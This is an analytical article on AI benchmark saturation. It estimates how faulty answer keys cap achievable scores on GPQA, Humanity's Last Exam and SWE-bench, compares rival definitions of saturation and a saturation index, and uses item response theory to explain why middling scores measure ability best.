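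A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose 26% of the collection is faulty and a specialist matches a faulty key only by chance, one time in four. Specialists must then get 79% of the sound questions right to reach 65% overall. If their answers are independent, two specialists both match the key on 62% of the sound questions and 6% of the faulty ones, so only 3.4% of the questions on which both match are faulty. The real figure could be higher, because specialists in the same field may share a misconception.

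A later audit produced a similar figure. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) used GPQA Diamond to build a collection of worked solutions with deliberate errors, and its experts had to study each question closely. They disagreed with the question writers on seven of the 198 questions (3.5%) and marked those as unreliable. For several of them, one of the original specialists had already expressed doubt.

If those seven questions are the only faulty ones and no system can give the answers marked correct for them, the ceiling is 191 out of 198, or 96.5%. The best scores are now about that high. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* gives 95.45% as the best result in its own runs. Vals AI stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores had clustered near the top. So unless newer systems have learned the answer key, they can solve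 most of the 16 questions that seemed out of reach when Krakauer's curve levelled off at 92%.

GPT-6 Astra didn't necessarily miss exactly the seven unreliable questions, since it may have guessed one or two of them right and missed as many sound ones. An expert who disagrees with a question's writer may also be wrong, in which case the ceiling is higher.

Land and Bikel ran into the same difficulty when they searched for wrong keys by looking at patterns in many models' answers. Their method flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions it covered. On those questions, weak models answer nearly at random, while strong models agree on an option that is wrong according to the key. The key may be wrong, but GPQA's writers also designed the wrong options to look plausible, and strong models may know just enough to fall for them. Land and Bikel could not check graduate-level science themselves, so they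 assumed all the GPQA keys were correct and counted the six flags as false alarms, though some could be real errors.

### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE used a kind of filter that tends to select faulty questions, followed by a weaker check. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for scientific research, noticed odd answers in HLE while testing its own software. Using an AI literature search and human review, it reported that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that published research directly contradicts. The Decoder reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

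HLE's maintainers checked questions in this area themselves and found errors in 18%. When they used a procedure closer to FutureHouse's, the figure rose to 25%, just below the bottom of FutureHouse's range. Most of the difference therefore comes from the rule for counting a disagreement as an error. Published research is also an imperfect standard for checking answers, since papers contradict each other and a question may rest on newer work. Neither group's figures cover mathematics, physics or the humanities, so they can't be used to set a ceiling for the whole exam.

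Zhai and colleagues, at Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written explanation separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions as published. Two independent teams proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, which led to 1,143 revised items. The researchers classed the remaining 689 as uncertain.

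Only 27% of HLE passed unchanged, but not all of the other 73% is faulty. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation, which graders don't use, and the uncertain items may be sound. In engineering and the humanities, the reviewers could not determine whether most of the answers they questioned were correct, while in mathematics and biology they judged more than a third of the questioned answers wrong.

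The models' scores can be used to estimate how many questions or answer keys really changed. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% on the original and 43.3% on the corrected version, a gain of 10 points. On the items with a revised question or answer, it gained 38 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. If its score on the other items stayed the same, the revised items must make up about 26% of the total, since 26% of 38 is 10. The same calculation gives between 24% and 29% for the other models in the table.

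That also allows a rough estimate of the ceiling. The models matched the original keys on 8 to 20% of the items that later needed correction. With ε at 0.26 and q in that range, the ceiling of the original text-only set is between 76% and 79% if all the uncertain items are sound. Any faults among them would probably lower it. The best score in the comparison was 40%, from Gemini 3 Pro, so models were still far below the ceiling in early 2026. Even so, the faults had already lowered every model's score by 8 to 12 points.

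The repaired items were easier for some models. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on them, but only about 24% on the rest. HLE's filter would produce such a gap, because it admitted sound questions only if they were too hard for the models, but could admit easy questions with wrong keys. The gap could also have other explanations. Zhai and colleagues used models to suggest and check repairs, which may have pulled some of the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. The rest of the items also include the 689 uncertain ones, some of which may still be broken.

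### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500 that seemed clear and fairly graded. For its 2026 audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, and a second team checked the faults they reported. About 49 of these tasks had tests that required some arbitrary detail, 26 had tests for features that the description didn't mention, and 7 had other problems. These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, which puts the ceiling at 83.6%.

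Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had estimated that only 5 to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. Writing for Epoch AI, they found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions to the public leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) faulty. Applying that rate to all 85 unsolved tasks implied that about 6% of the benchmark was faulty. Also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

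If the ceiling was 90 to 95%, the best score in February 2026, 80.9%, was still at least nine points below it, and the slow progress of the previous six months would need another explanation. The ceiling could explain most of the slow progress if OpenAI's figure is right.

Chance alone can't account for the gap. The standard error of 14 out of 40 is 7.5 points, so the true share of faulty tasks among the unsolved ones was probably below 50%, while OpenAI found 59% in its own set. The choice of tasks is also an unlikely explanation. If OpenAI's 138 tasks included all 85 of the unsolved ones, and 30 of those were faulty, as Brand and Denain's rate implies, then 52 of the other 53 would have to be faulty to bring the total to 82. That is hard to believe, especially since the best systems had solved those 53 at least once.

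More likely, the two teams would have judged many of the same tasks differently. Brand and Denain tried to be strict, counting a task as faulty if its tests went even slightly beyond the description. In one case, the description mentioned negative hours and the tests also covered negative minutes. They thought that someone who knew each project's conventions might accept more tasks and find only about 5% faulty. OpenAI's larger team instead found more faults. Its reviewers also counted tasks that a flaw made "extremely difficult", even if not impossible.

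That last point may explain much of the gap between the two estimates. If the 31 "almost impossible" tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are all among the 82, only about 51 are left that it couldn't pass, or 10% of the benchmark, which is the top of Brand and Denain's range. One estimate may be counting the tasks that have a serious flaw, and the other the tasks that will stop a system that knows or guesses what the tests require.

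The ceiling could be lower than 83.6% for a system that has never seen the tasks. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of them may also have unfair tests that o3 passed from memory. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark, each reproduced parts of the original fixes or exact details of the task descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one fix word for word. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although its page still gives the old estimate of 5 to 10%.

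OpenAI changed its method for SWE-Bench Pro, whose best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Its July 2026 audit began with an automatic check of all 731 public tasks, which used the models' attempts and the tests as evidence and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%.

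The engineers had to form their own view of a task before they saw the automatic analysis, which should have reduced its influence on them. But they reviewed only flagged tasks, so their results don't show how often they would have called an unflagged task broken, or how many broken tasks the automatic check missed.

Weak tests are the fault most likely to go unnoticed, because they produce passes instead of suspicious failures. The engineers named them as the main problem more than twice as often as the agents did. A programmer who had earlier audited 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks with Claude's help found that weak tests were the most common problem. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one, so a solution that still required an email would have passed.

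## When a benchmark counts as saturated

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when its scores have risen as far as they usefully can, but they disagree about how to tell when that has happened. Some compare systems' scores with human scores, and some use a round-number threshold such as 90%. Others check whether the remaining errors come from faulty items, or whether the scores still distinguish the best systems from one another. Each of these criteria gives the wrong answer for some benchmarks.

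### Four rival definitions

Scale AI, a data company that helped create Humanity's Last Exam, wrote in *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) that MMLU and GPQA were no longer strong signals of progress because frontier models had reached or exceeded human level on them.

Experts score 81.3% on GPQA Diamond, according to the reference site labindex. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists five leading scores from 2025, ranging from 82.9% for GLM 4.6 to 87.7% for Grok 4. All five systems scored higher than the experts, but the best score has since risen to about 96%. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, argues in the podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that GPQA was not really saturated until the winter of 2025, two years after its release.

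Whether a model has reached human level also depends on which people take the test. Skilled non-experts with access to the web scored 34% on GPQA. GPT-4 scored 38.8% on the Diamond questions when the benchmark came out, so by that standard it was already above human level.

A fixed threshold is easier to apply. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), the threshold is 90%, and a benchmark no longer separates the best models once a critical mass of models exceeds it. Krakauer uses the same figure.

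But the mark can be too high or too low. If OpenAI's count of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified is right, the ceiling is 83.6%, so a perfect system that hadn't learned the answer key would never reach 90%, and the benchmark would never count as saturated. On a sound test with 10,000 items, the mark can be too low. Systems that score 92% and 96% are 12 standard errors apart, and the better one makes half as many mistakes, so the test still separates them very well. In its own method, the financial-services paper measures how well each benchmark separates recent top scorers, and gives it less weight as the differences shrink, instead of relying on the mark.

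Another approach is to look at what the best systems still get wrong. If they fail only on faulty items, the benchmark has nothing more to measure. OpenAI suggested in February 2026 that this might be true of SWE-bench Verified, when the best score was 80.9%. An Anthropic model later reached 93.9%. A co-creator of SWE-bench, who posts on Hacker News as ofirpress, called the benchmark saturated at that score but said anyone who hadn't reached it still had room to improve.

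To score 93.9%, the model must have passed at least 63% of the tasks that OpenAI's audit implies are faulty. Scores could therefore still rise by 13 points when few sound tasks were left to solve, though some of that rise may come from memorization. The definition can also fail in the other direction, since Vendrow and colleagues found real model mistakes among the last errors on tests that most researchers no longer considered useful.

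The remaining definition is based on how much scores differ, regardless of how high they are. Krakauer measures this with the standard deviation of the scores of models released at about the same time, and counts a benchmark as saturated when that figure approaches zero. The result depends heavily on which models are in the group. If five leading systems all score 95% and a small one scores 60%, the standard deviation is 13 points, even though the benchmark can't separate the leaders.

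Akhtar and colleagues avoid that problem by looking only at the top scores. But the best systems can also score alike on a benchmark that none of them has come close to solving, so they set two conditions for saturation:

1. The scores of the best systems are statistically indistinguishable.
2. Those scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling.

If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated, but this can end when a new kind of system appears. In slides for the same work, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on which systems clustered below the ceiling until a breakthrough in system design.

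### The saturation index

To measure the first condition, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores on a benchmark and compare the highest, s₁, with the fifth highest, s₅. They chose five because most of their benchmarks had scores for five to seven recent, capable models. Using fewer scores makes the result unstable, and using more would include older systems.

The gap means little without an estimate of the error in it. The usual formula divides by the number of items, n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by a smaller effective number:

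effective size = n^0.5

standard error of the gap = √((s₁(1−s₁) + s₅(1−s₅))/n^0.5)

The benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full item count n, the largest would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated. Using the square root of n instead reduces that effect.

They then divide the gap by its standard error to get R, and turn R into an index between 0 and 1:

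R = (s₁ − s₅)/standard error of the gap

saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap between them grows relative to its error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues label values below 0.01 "very low", 0.01 to 0.3 "low", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.7 to 0.9 "high", and 0.9 or above "very high".

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best system scores 94% and the fifth scores 92%. The choice of effective size then decides the result:

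| | With n^0.5 | With the full n |
|---|---|---|
| Items that count | 20 | 400 |
| Standard error of the gap | 8.1 points | 1.8 points |
| R | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| Saturation index | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Label | very high | low |

The full n is the standard choice in statistics, but here it gives the more misleading label. If five systems each had a true accuracy of 93% on such questions, chance alone would typically put the best and worst scores about 3 points apart on 400 items, or about 2 points apart if the systems' item scores had a correlation of 0.5. The gap in the example is no larger than that. The formula for R assumes that the two systems were picked in advance, but they were picked because they scored highest and lowest of the five. With the full n, the benchmark therefore tends to be labelled "low" saturation even when all five systems are equally able.

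Taking the square root of the number of items overcorrects for this on large tests. With 10,000 items and the same two scores, the gap between the scores is 5.5 ordinary standard errors, far more than luck would produce. But the square root reduces the effective size to 100, which gives an index of 0.73 and the label "high".

There is a reasonable case for some allowance of this kind, because the ordinary formula leaves out differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets between the scores on a leaderboard. Nothing in that case points to the square root in particular. Akhtar and colleagues present it as a compromise between the full n and ignoring test size altogether, and they checked how much the choice matters:

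| Change to the method | Rank correlation with the original index | Benchmarks that keep their label |
|---|---|---|
| Top three systems instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Test size ignored (n^0) | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Full test size (n^1) | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks hardly changes, but only 11 of the 60 keep their label with the full n. Akhtar and colleagues stress that most of the others move only to a neighbouring label. The index is therefore much better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

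*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) reuses the index, with the same settings, on seven creative-writing and related benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues caution that scores from a judge and ratings based on comparisons between systems need their own error estimates.

### Results for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues began with 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others to cover more languages and formats. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

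Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those released in the previous two years, 42.9% had a high or very high index, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that also included the other properties.

The other consistent predictor was size. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. A gap between scores of 94% and 92% gives an index of 0.94 with 400 items and 0.73 with 10,000, so larger tests would tend to have lower values even if their scores were no more spread out.

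Many benchmark builders keep their test questions private so that models can't train on them. The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and the slides list private test sets among the safeguards that don't work. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a useful effect. Privacy might also keep scores meaningful without delaying saturation, because models can reach the ceiling without having trained on the test questions.

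Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, had stayed unsaturated despite long use. Akhtar and colleagues are cautious about the finding on expert-written benchmarks because the crowdsourced benchmarks in the study were older on average, which makes the effect of age hard to separate from that of the writing method. Multilingual benchmarks also appeared more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average.

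Forty benchmarks had documented problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or leaked test data, and these were more saturated than the other 20. The problems could contribute to saturation by limiting the best systems to the same maximum score. But the benchmarks with known problems were also about 21 months older, and people have had more time to find problems in older tests. The study's data are not enough to separate these explanations.

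### Clusters below 100%

The index measures only whether the best systems score alike. For the second condition, Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best system always counts as being at the ceiling, whatever its score.

The index can be high even when scores are well below the maximum. The top five systems on LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly replace its questions, were within 1.1 points of each other at about 79%, which gives an index of 0.99. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. LiveBench's index is higher mainly because the standard error is larger for scores nearer the middle of the scale. Akhtar and colleagues label LiveBench "very high saturation" but suggest in their discussion that it has stagnated.

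They may be right, but the scores alone can't show whether they are, just as the scores couldn't explain the flat line at 90% on the invented test. If five systems score between 79% and 80% on that test, the index is above 0.99 whether the last 40 items are too hard for them or have wrong answer keys.

The 29 benchmarks in the headline result are those on which the top five models score nearly alike, so they can include both saturated and stagnated ones.

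Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They wanted an index that anyone could reproduce from a leaderboard without a hand-estimated ceiling, and they point out that reliable estimates of ceilings and evaluation noise are rare. They advise against treating a task as solved when scores cluster tightly at a low level, because a new kind of system may spread the scores out again. They also recommend following leaderboards over time to distinguish real saturation from a temporary plateau.

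That advice is sound for a cluster of scores at 30% but less useful at 80%, where a ceiling is plausible. Waiting gives an answer if the scores eventually rise, but if they don't, the systems may still be too weak. Auditing the failed items can show sooner whether the items are faulty or just too hard for current systems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* makes a rough split of this kind for a set of very hard mathematics problems. It allows 10% for faulty items and puts about another 20% beyond the models of the time.

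### What a near-perfect score can hide

Even when systems really are near the ceiling, an average score can hide differences between them. If two systems both score 97%, one might fail the same few questions on every run while the other fails different questions each time. A person who relies on the answers would need to know which kind of failure to expect.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *Humanity’s First Exam*. Their benchmark, built by Google DeepMind and other Google teams, has 544 elementary prompts in text and images, in 136 families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

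The researchers started with model failures that people had posted on social media and wrote new prompts that each tested a single skill. Each prompt had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then built each family around one of these prompts and tested 18 models.

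The top five systems got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right. When one success in four attempts was enough, they scored 100% by family. On the strictest measure, a system must answer all four prompts in a family correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The top five averaged 85.8% on that measure, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Some drop is unavoidable when a system needs 16 correct answers in a row. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a system would pass only 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. At 97%, a system makes about 65 mistakes in 2,176 answers. If they all fall in the 19 or so families that an average top-five system fails, it gets about one in five answers wrong in those families. Across the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and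 extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

The stricter grading also separates the systems better. Grading 544 prompts individually gives scores of 98% and 96%, for a saturation index of 0.85 ("high") under Akhtar and colleagues' formula. Grading the same questions as 136 families gives scores of 92.4% and 80.5%, for an index of 0.48 ("moderate"). A benchmark that looks saturated under one grading method may therefore still be useful under another.

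The researchers deliberately chose prompts that at least one model had gotten wrong, so the 85.8% does not estimate how often these systems fail on everyday questions. This filter also lets faulty items through. The perfect score when one success in four attempts is enough is evidence against plainly wrong answer keys, since systems that answer correctly would rarely match a wrong key even once. It is weaker evidence against ambiguous prompts. A system equally likely to take either of two readings would match the key at least once in four attempts 94% of the time, but on all four only 6% of the time, so an ambiguous prompt could produce the same results as an unreliable system.

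Humanity's First Exam may not stay difficult for long. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models made significant progress over the previous six months, and it invites the public to submit new everyday questions that models still get wrong.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines transcripts of items that models had already solved, to see whether differences between the transcripts help predict performance on harder tasks. It concludes that they carry information about ability beyond the benchmark score. If that holds up, evaluators could learn more from old benchmarks, but they would still need harder tasks to check the predictions.

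### Saturation as a sign of success

If a test covers a clearly defined task and its items are sound, scores near the ceiling mean that systems can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues make this point and describe saturation as neutral, though much writing on benchmarks treats it as a defect. Saturation becomes a problem when systems score alike only because the test is too small, too noisy or too narrow to show how they differ.

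Burnham thinks even a benchmark that systems solve completely on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. His colleague Tom Adamczewski worked on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a system has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and many of the tasks he created early in the project are already saturated. One of the hardest tasks that a system has definitely completed is rebuilding a program of about 16,000 lines of code, which he guesses would take an unassisted engineer several weeks. The saturated tasks are no use for ranking the best systems, but they show that AI can do work of that size when the specification is exact.

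Adamczewski adds that evaluators would be much worse off if every benchmark were saturated, since they could no longer tell which systems were better. The two views are compatible, because a test that is no longer useful for ranking systems can still be good evidence of what they can do.

The strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the benchmark's items. Akhtar and Reuel describe saturation on a benchmark with known faults as the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about AI's abilities has been settled. They are particularly concerned about regulations that name fixed lists of benchmarks, since lawmakers often can't update the lists as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

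## Why middling scores carry the most information

Scores near zero or 100% are poor evidence of how able a system is. Middling scores are the best evidence, and if the highest achievable score is below 100%, the most informative scores are lower too.

### The standard error in logits

On the invented test of 200 items, the standard error of the score is 3.5 percentage points at a score of 50%, 1.5 points at 95% and 0.7 points at 99%. High scores still measure ability less precisely than middling ones, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at the top and a small difference in score there corresponds to a large difference in ability.

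To turn an error in the score into an error in ability, divide it by the slope of the curve. If ability is in logits and the ceiling is 100%, the slope is p(1−p), which gives

standard error in logits ≈ √(p(1−p)/n) / (p(1−p)) = 1/√(n·p(1−p))

With 200 items, the standard error is 0.14 logits at a score of 50%, 0.32 at 95% and 0.71 at 99%. If the frontier gains one logit a year, as in the earlier example, those errors equal about seven weeks, four months and eight and a half months of progress. A test would need about 5,000 items to measure a system scoring 99% as precisely as 200 items measure one scoring 50%.

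The formula is an approximation, and it fails at the very end of the scale. A system that gets all 200 items right has an infinite logit, but its true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1.5%.

*A Theory of Test Scores* (Lord, 1952) warned against treating a small standard error as proof that a test measures precisely. In its example, very weak examinees average 0.3 correct answers with a standard error of perhaps 0.2, and a clearly abler group averages 0.31. The error is small because almost everyone gets nearly everything wrong, so the test barely separates the two groups.

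### Item response theory and its measure of information

Lord wanted a measure of ability that, unlike a raw score, wouldn't depend on which items were on the test. He assumed that the chance of a correct answer rises with ability along an S-shaped curve taken from the normal distribution. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, used the logistic curve instead, which is easier to work with and, when suitably scaled, differs from Lord's by less than one percentage point everywhere. In both versions, items can differ in difficulty and in discrimination, which is how steeply that chance rises with ability.

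Lord measured a test's power to separate people at a given ability by dividing the slope of the expected score by the standard deviation of scores at that ability. Birnbaum squared this ratio and called it information:

information = (slope of the expected score)² / (variance of the score)

With enough items, the standard error of an ability estimate is 1/√information. For one item in the simplest model, the slope and the variance are both p(1−p), so the information is also p(1−p). It is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. Information from independent items adds up, so for n equally hard items the standard error is again 1/√(np(1−p)) logits. If an item has discrimination a, its information is a²p(1−p), so doubling the discrimination quadruples the information at the same p.

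### How a ceiling lowers the best score

Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added an upper limit to the item curve to allow for careless mistakes by able students. The change improved the fit in only two of four data sets and left the students' ability estimates generally unchanged. It may matter more for AI benchmarks, where the best systems often score close to the limit.

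Suppose that each item has a chance 1 − c of being faulty, that no system can match a faulty key, and that guessing never helps. The chance of a point on an item is then s = c·p. As ability rises, p increases at a rate of p(1−p), so s increases at a rate of c·p(1−p). The variance of the result on one item is s(1−s), or c·p(1−c·p). Birnbaum's definition gives

information per item = [c·p(1−p)]² / [c·p(1−c·p)] = c·p(1−p)²/(1−c·p)

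With c = 1, this is p(1−p) again. Setting the derivative to zero to find the maximum gives 1 − 3p + 2c·p² = 0. For c = 0.9, the solution is p = 0.46, so the most informative observed score is about 41%.

| Observed score on 200 items | Standard error in logits, ceiling 100% | Standard error in logits, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 41% | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
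| 80% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 85% | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 89% | 0.23 | 2.24 |

The ceiling hardly matters for scores below 50%. A score of 85% carries about one twelfth of the maximum information if the ceiling is 90%, but about half if it is 100%. Close to the ceiling, the score barely changes with ability, while chance still affects how many faulty items are in the test. The last figure in the table is only a rough guide because the approximation is poor so close to the ceiling.

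An audit can recover part of the lost precision. If auditors find and remove exactly 20 faulty items, a score of 85% becomes 170 right out of 180, and the standard error falls from 0.53 to 0.33 logits. That is still worse than the 0.20 for a flawless test, because most of the sound items are too easy for the system.

### How much a wrong ceiling matters

High scores have a second weakness, which more items can't cure. To estimate ability, a forecaster has to assume a ceiling, and the estimate depends on that assumption:

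ability in logits = ln(p/(1−p)) = ln(s/(c−s))

| Observed score | Ability if c = 1 | Ability if c = 0.93 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.11 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.82 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.40 | 1.20 |

Moving the ceiling by one point changes the estimate by roughly one logit divided by the number of points between the score and the ceiling. The change is about 0.02 logits for a score 43 points below the ceiling and about 0.33 logits for a score three points below it.

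OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified puts the ceiling at 83.6%, while the lowest estimate from Brand and Denain is 90%. The frontier score of February 2026, 80.9%, corresponds to an ability of 3.4 logits under the first ceiling and 2.2 under the second. An older score of 33% corresponds to −0.43 or −0.55. The choice of ceiling therefore changes the ability estimate about ten times as much for the newer score, which also distorts any trend drawn through both.

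### The lower end

Guessing makes low scores less informative, as faulty items do for high scores. If a system scores 30% on a four-option test, most of its points could come from lucky guesses. With 200 items, the standard error of its ability estimate is 0.69 logits, compared with 0.15 for the same score on a test with written answers.

Guessing also raises the most informative score. With a guessing floor of 25%, the midpoint between the floor and a perfect score is 62.5%. Lord reported that the most informative score is appreciably higher than this midpoint, and under Birnbaum's definition it is about 68% for equally hard items.

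Wainer (1981), in *Some Standard Errors in Item Response Theory IRT*, showed that estimating the floor from the data can badly damage the accuracy of the estimated difficulty. According to the manual for the testing software Winsteps, *ASYMPTOTE= item upper and lower asymptotes = No*, estimates of the floor or ceiling may be poor when there are few data near it, so many analysts supply a value themselves. The number of answer options suggests a value for the floor, but not for the ceiling. Land and Bikel fixed the floor at one half or one quarter when they first estimated the models' abilities, though they point out that it can be lower if a wrong option is especially attractive.

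On very hard benchmarks, scores stay flat near the bottom as weak models improve, even when guessing is useless. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath although GPT-2 is much more capable. Such scores can't be used to predict when the rise will begin or how steep it will be. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them, so most of the data lie on the flat part of the curve. They compare this problem to Owen's 2024 finding that language model performance is especially hard to forecast before scores reach the steep part.

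### Tests with easy and hard items

The calculations so far assume that all sound items are equally hard. On a real test, a score of 50% may mean that a system has an even chance of solving each item, or that it nearly always solves half of them and almost never solves the rest.

Suppose 100 of the 200 items lie three logits below the system's ability and 100 lie three logits above. The system has a 95% chance on each easy item and a 5% chance on each hard one, so it scores about 50%. But the standard error is 0.33 logits, as large as for a score of 95% on a test whose items all have the same difficulty. If the system always solved the easy items and never the hard ones, a somewhat better or worse system would also get 50%, so the score would be a very imprecise measure of ability. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 of their 20,986 items before fitting their model because every generative model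 had given the same answer.

A middling score is informative only if many items are near the system's level. In the simplest model, every item provides the same total information across the ability scale, whatever its difficulty, so spreading out the difficulties only moves information from the middle of the scale to the ends.

Lord thought that many tests of his day had too wide a spread of item difficulty. He compared five hypothetical 100-item tests, and the one with every item at 50% difficulty separated people best at all ability levels except the extremes, where only about 1% of examinees would fall. This design suits AI benchmarks less well, because the systems they compare can differ far more in ability. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) simulated a model's progress through training and found that the most informative items in HellaSwag,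 a commonsense test, were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end.

A more fundamental objection is that the advantage of middling scores depends on the shape of the item curve. Birnbaum describes a limiting case in which everyone above a certain ability solves an item and everyone below it fails. Chance plays no part with such items, so a score shows exactly which two item difficulties the system's ability lies between. If the difficulties were evenly spaced, a score of 95% would be as precise as one of 50%.

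Even then, middling scores would usually be more informative, because most designers include more items of middling difficulty. On the invented test, 60 items came within reach in the third half-year but only 10 in the last, so one extra item solved represents about three days of progress in the middle and 18 days at the end.

Standard item response models also assume that a more capable system has a better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) drops this assumption by adding a term for how well each system suits each item. Two systems with different strengths can both score 50% by solving different halves of a test, and a single ability estimate, however precise, doesn't show the difference.

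### When the last few per cent matter most

People who depend on a system may care little about its ability in logits. They want to know whether it fails once in 100 tasks or once in 1,000, and a middling score on a harder test is no substitute for knowing that failure rate. Improving from 99% to 99.9% cuts failures by 90%, and in logits it is as large a gain as going from 50% to 91%.

A high score also gives quite a precise estimate of the failure rate. A system that gets 198 of 200 items right has an estimated failure rate of 1%, with a standard error of only 0.7 points. This rules out a rate of 10% but can't distinguish 1% from 0.1%, since a system with the lower rate would fail an average of 0.2 items on such a test. Telling those rates apart takes thousands of items with exceptionally few errors in them. If one answer key in 100 is wrong, the wrong keys alone can produce ten times as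 many apparent failures as the real failures of a system that fails once in 1,000 tasks. Stricter grading, as in Humanity's First Exam, makes unreliable answers easier to see but doesn't remove that problem.

Lord generally advised judging a test by how well it separates people near the point where a decision will be made. To award one scholarship among 100 candidates, he would use items that the two best candidates each answer correctly about half the time. It wouldn't matter whether most of the others could answer them.

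### Choosing items by their information

Adaptive tests apply this idea to each system separately. The software estimates the system's ability, asks the unused question that is most informative at that ability level, updates the estimate and repeats. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) uses this approach to rank language models, skipping questions that a model would almost certainly get right or wrong.

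The share of correct answers is not a useful score on an adaptive test. If the software keeps choosing questions that each system has a 50% chance of answering correctly, strong and weak systems will both get about half right. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of an AI agent under continuing development, cautions that the pass rate on the selected questions need not match the rate on the full benchmark. The score has to be an ability estimate that accounts for the questions' difficulty.

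A simpler alternative is to choose one informative subset for all systems. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) does this by discarding items on which nearly all models get the same result, then adding up each remaining item's information across a group of models. With a fixed subset, however, some systems will get more items that provide little information about them.

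Hofmann and colleagues tested the adaptive method on six language models at many points during training. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of items in six benchmarks from the results of 102 other models. To check whether the ability estimates generalized beyond a single benchmark, they used a model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that measures the same skill. With ten adaptively chosen items, the predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for the plain score on ten random items. With 500 items, the average errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places.

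The method also extended HellaSwag's useful life. During the last 30% of one model's training, its plain score on the benchmark fluctuated around the same level, while its estimated ability kept rising.

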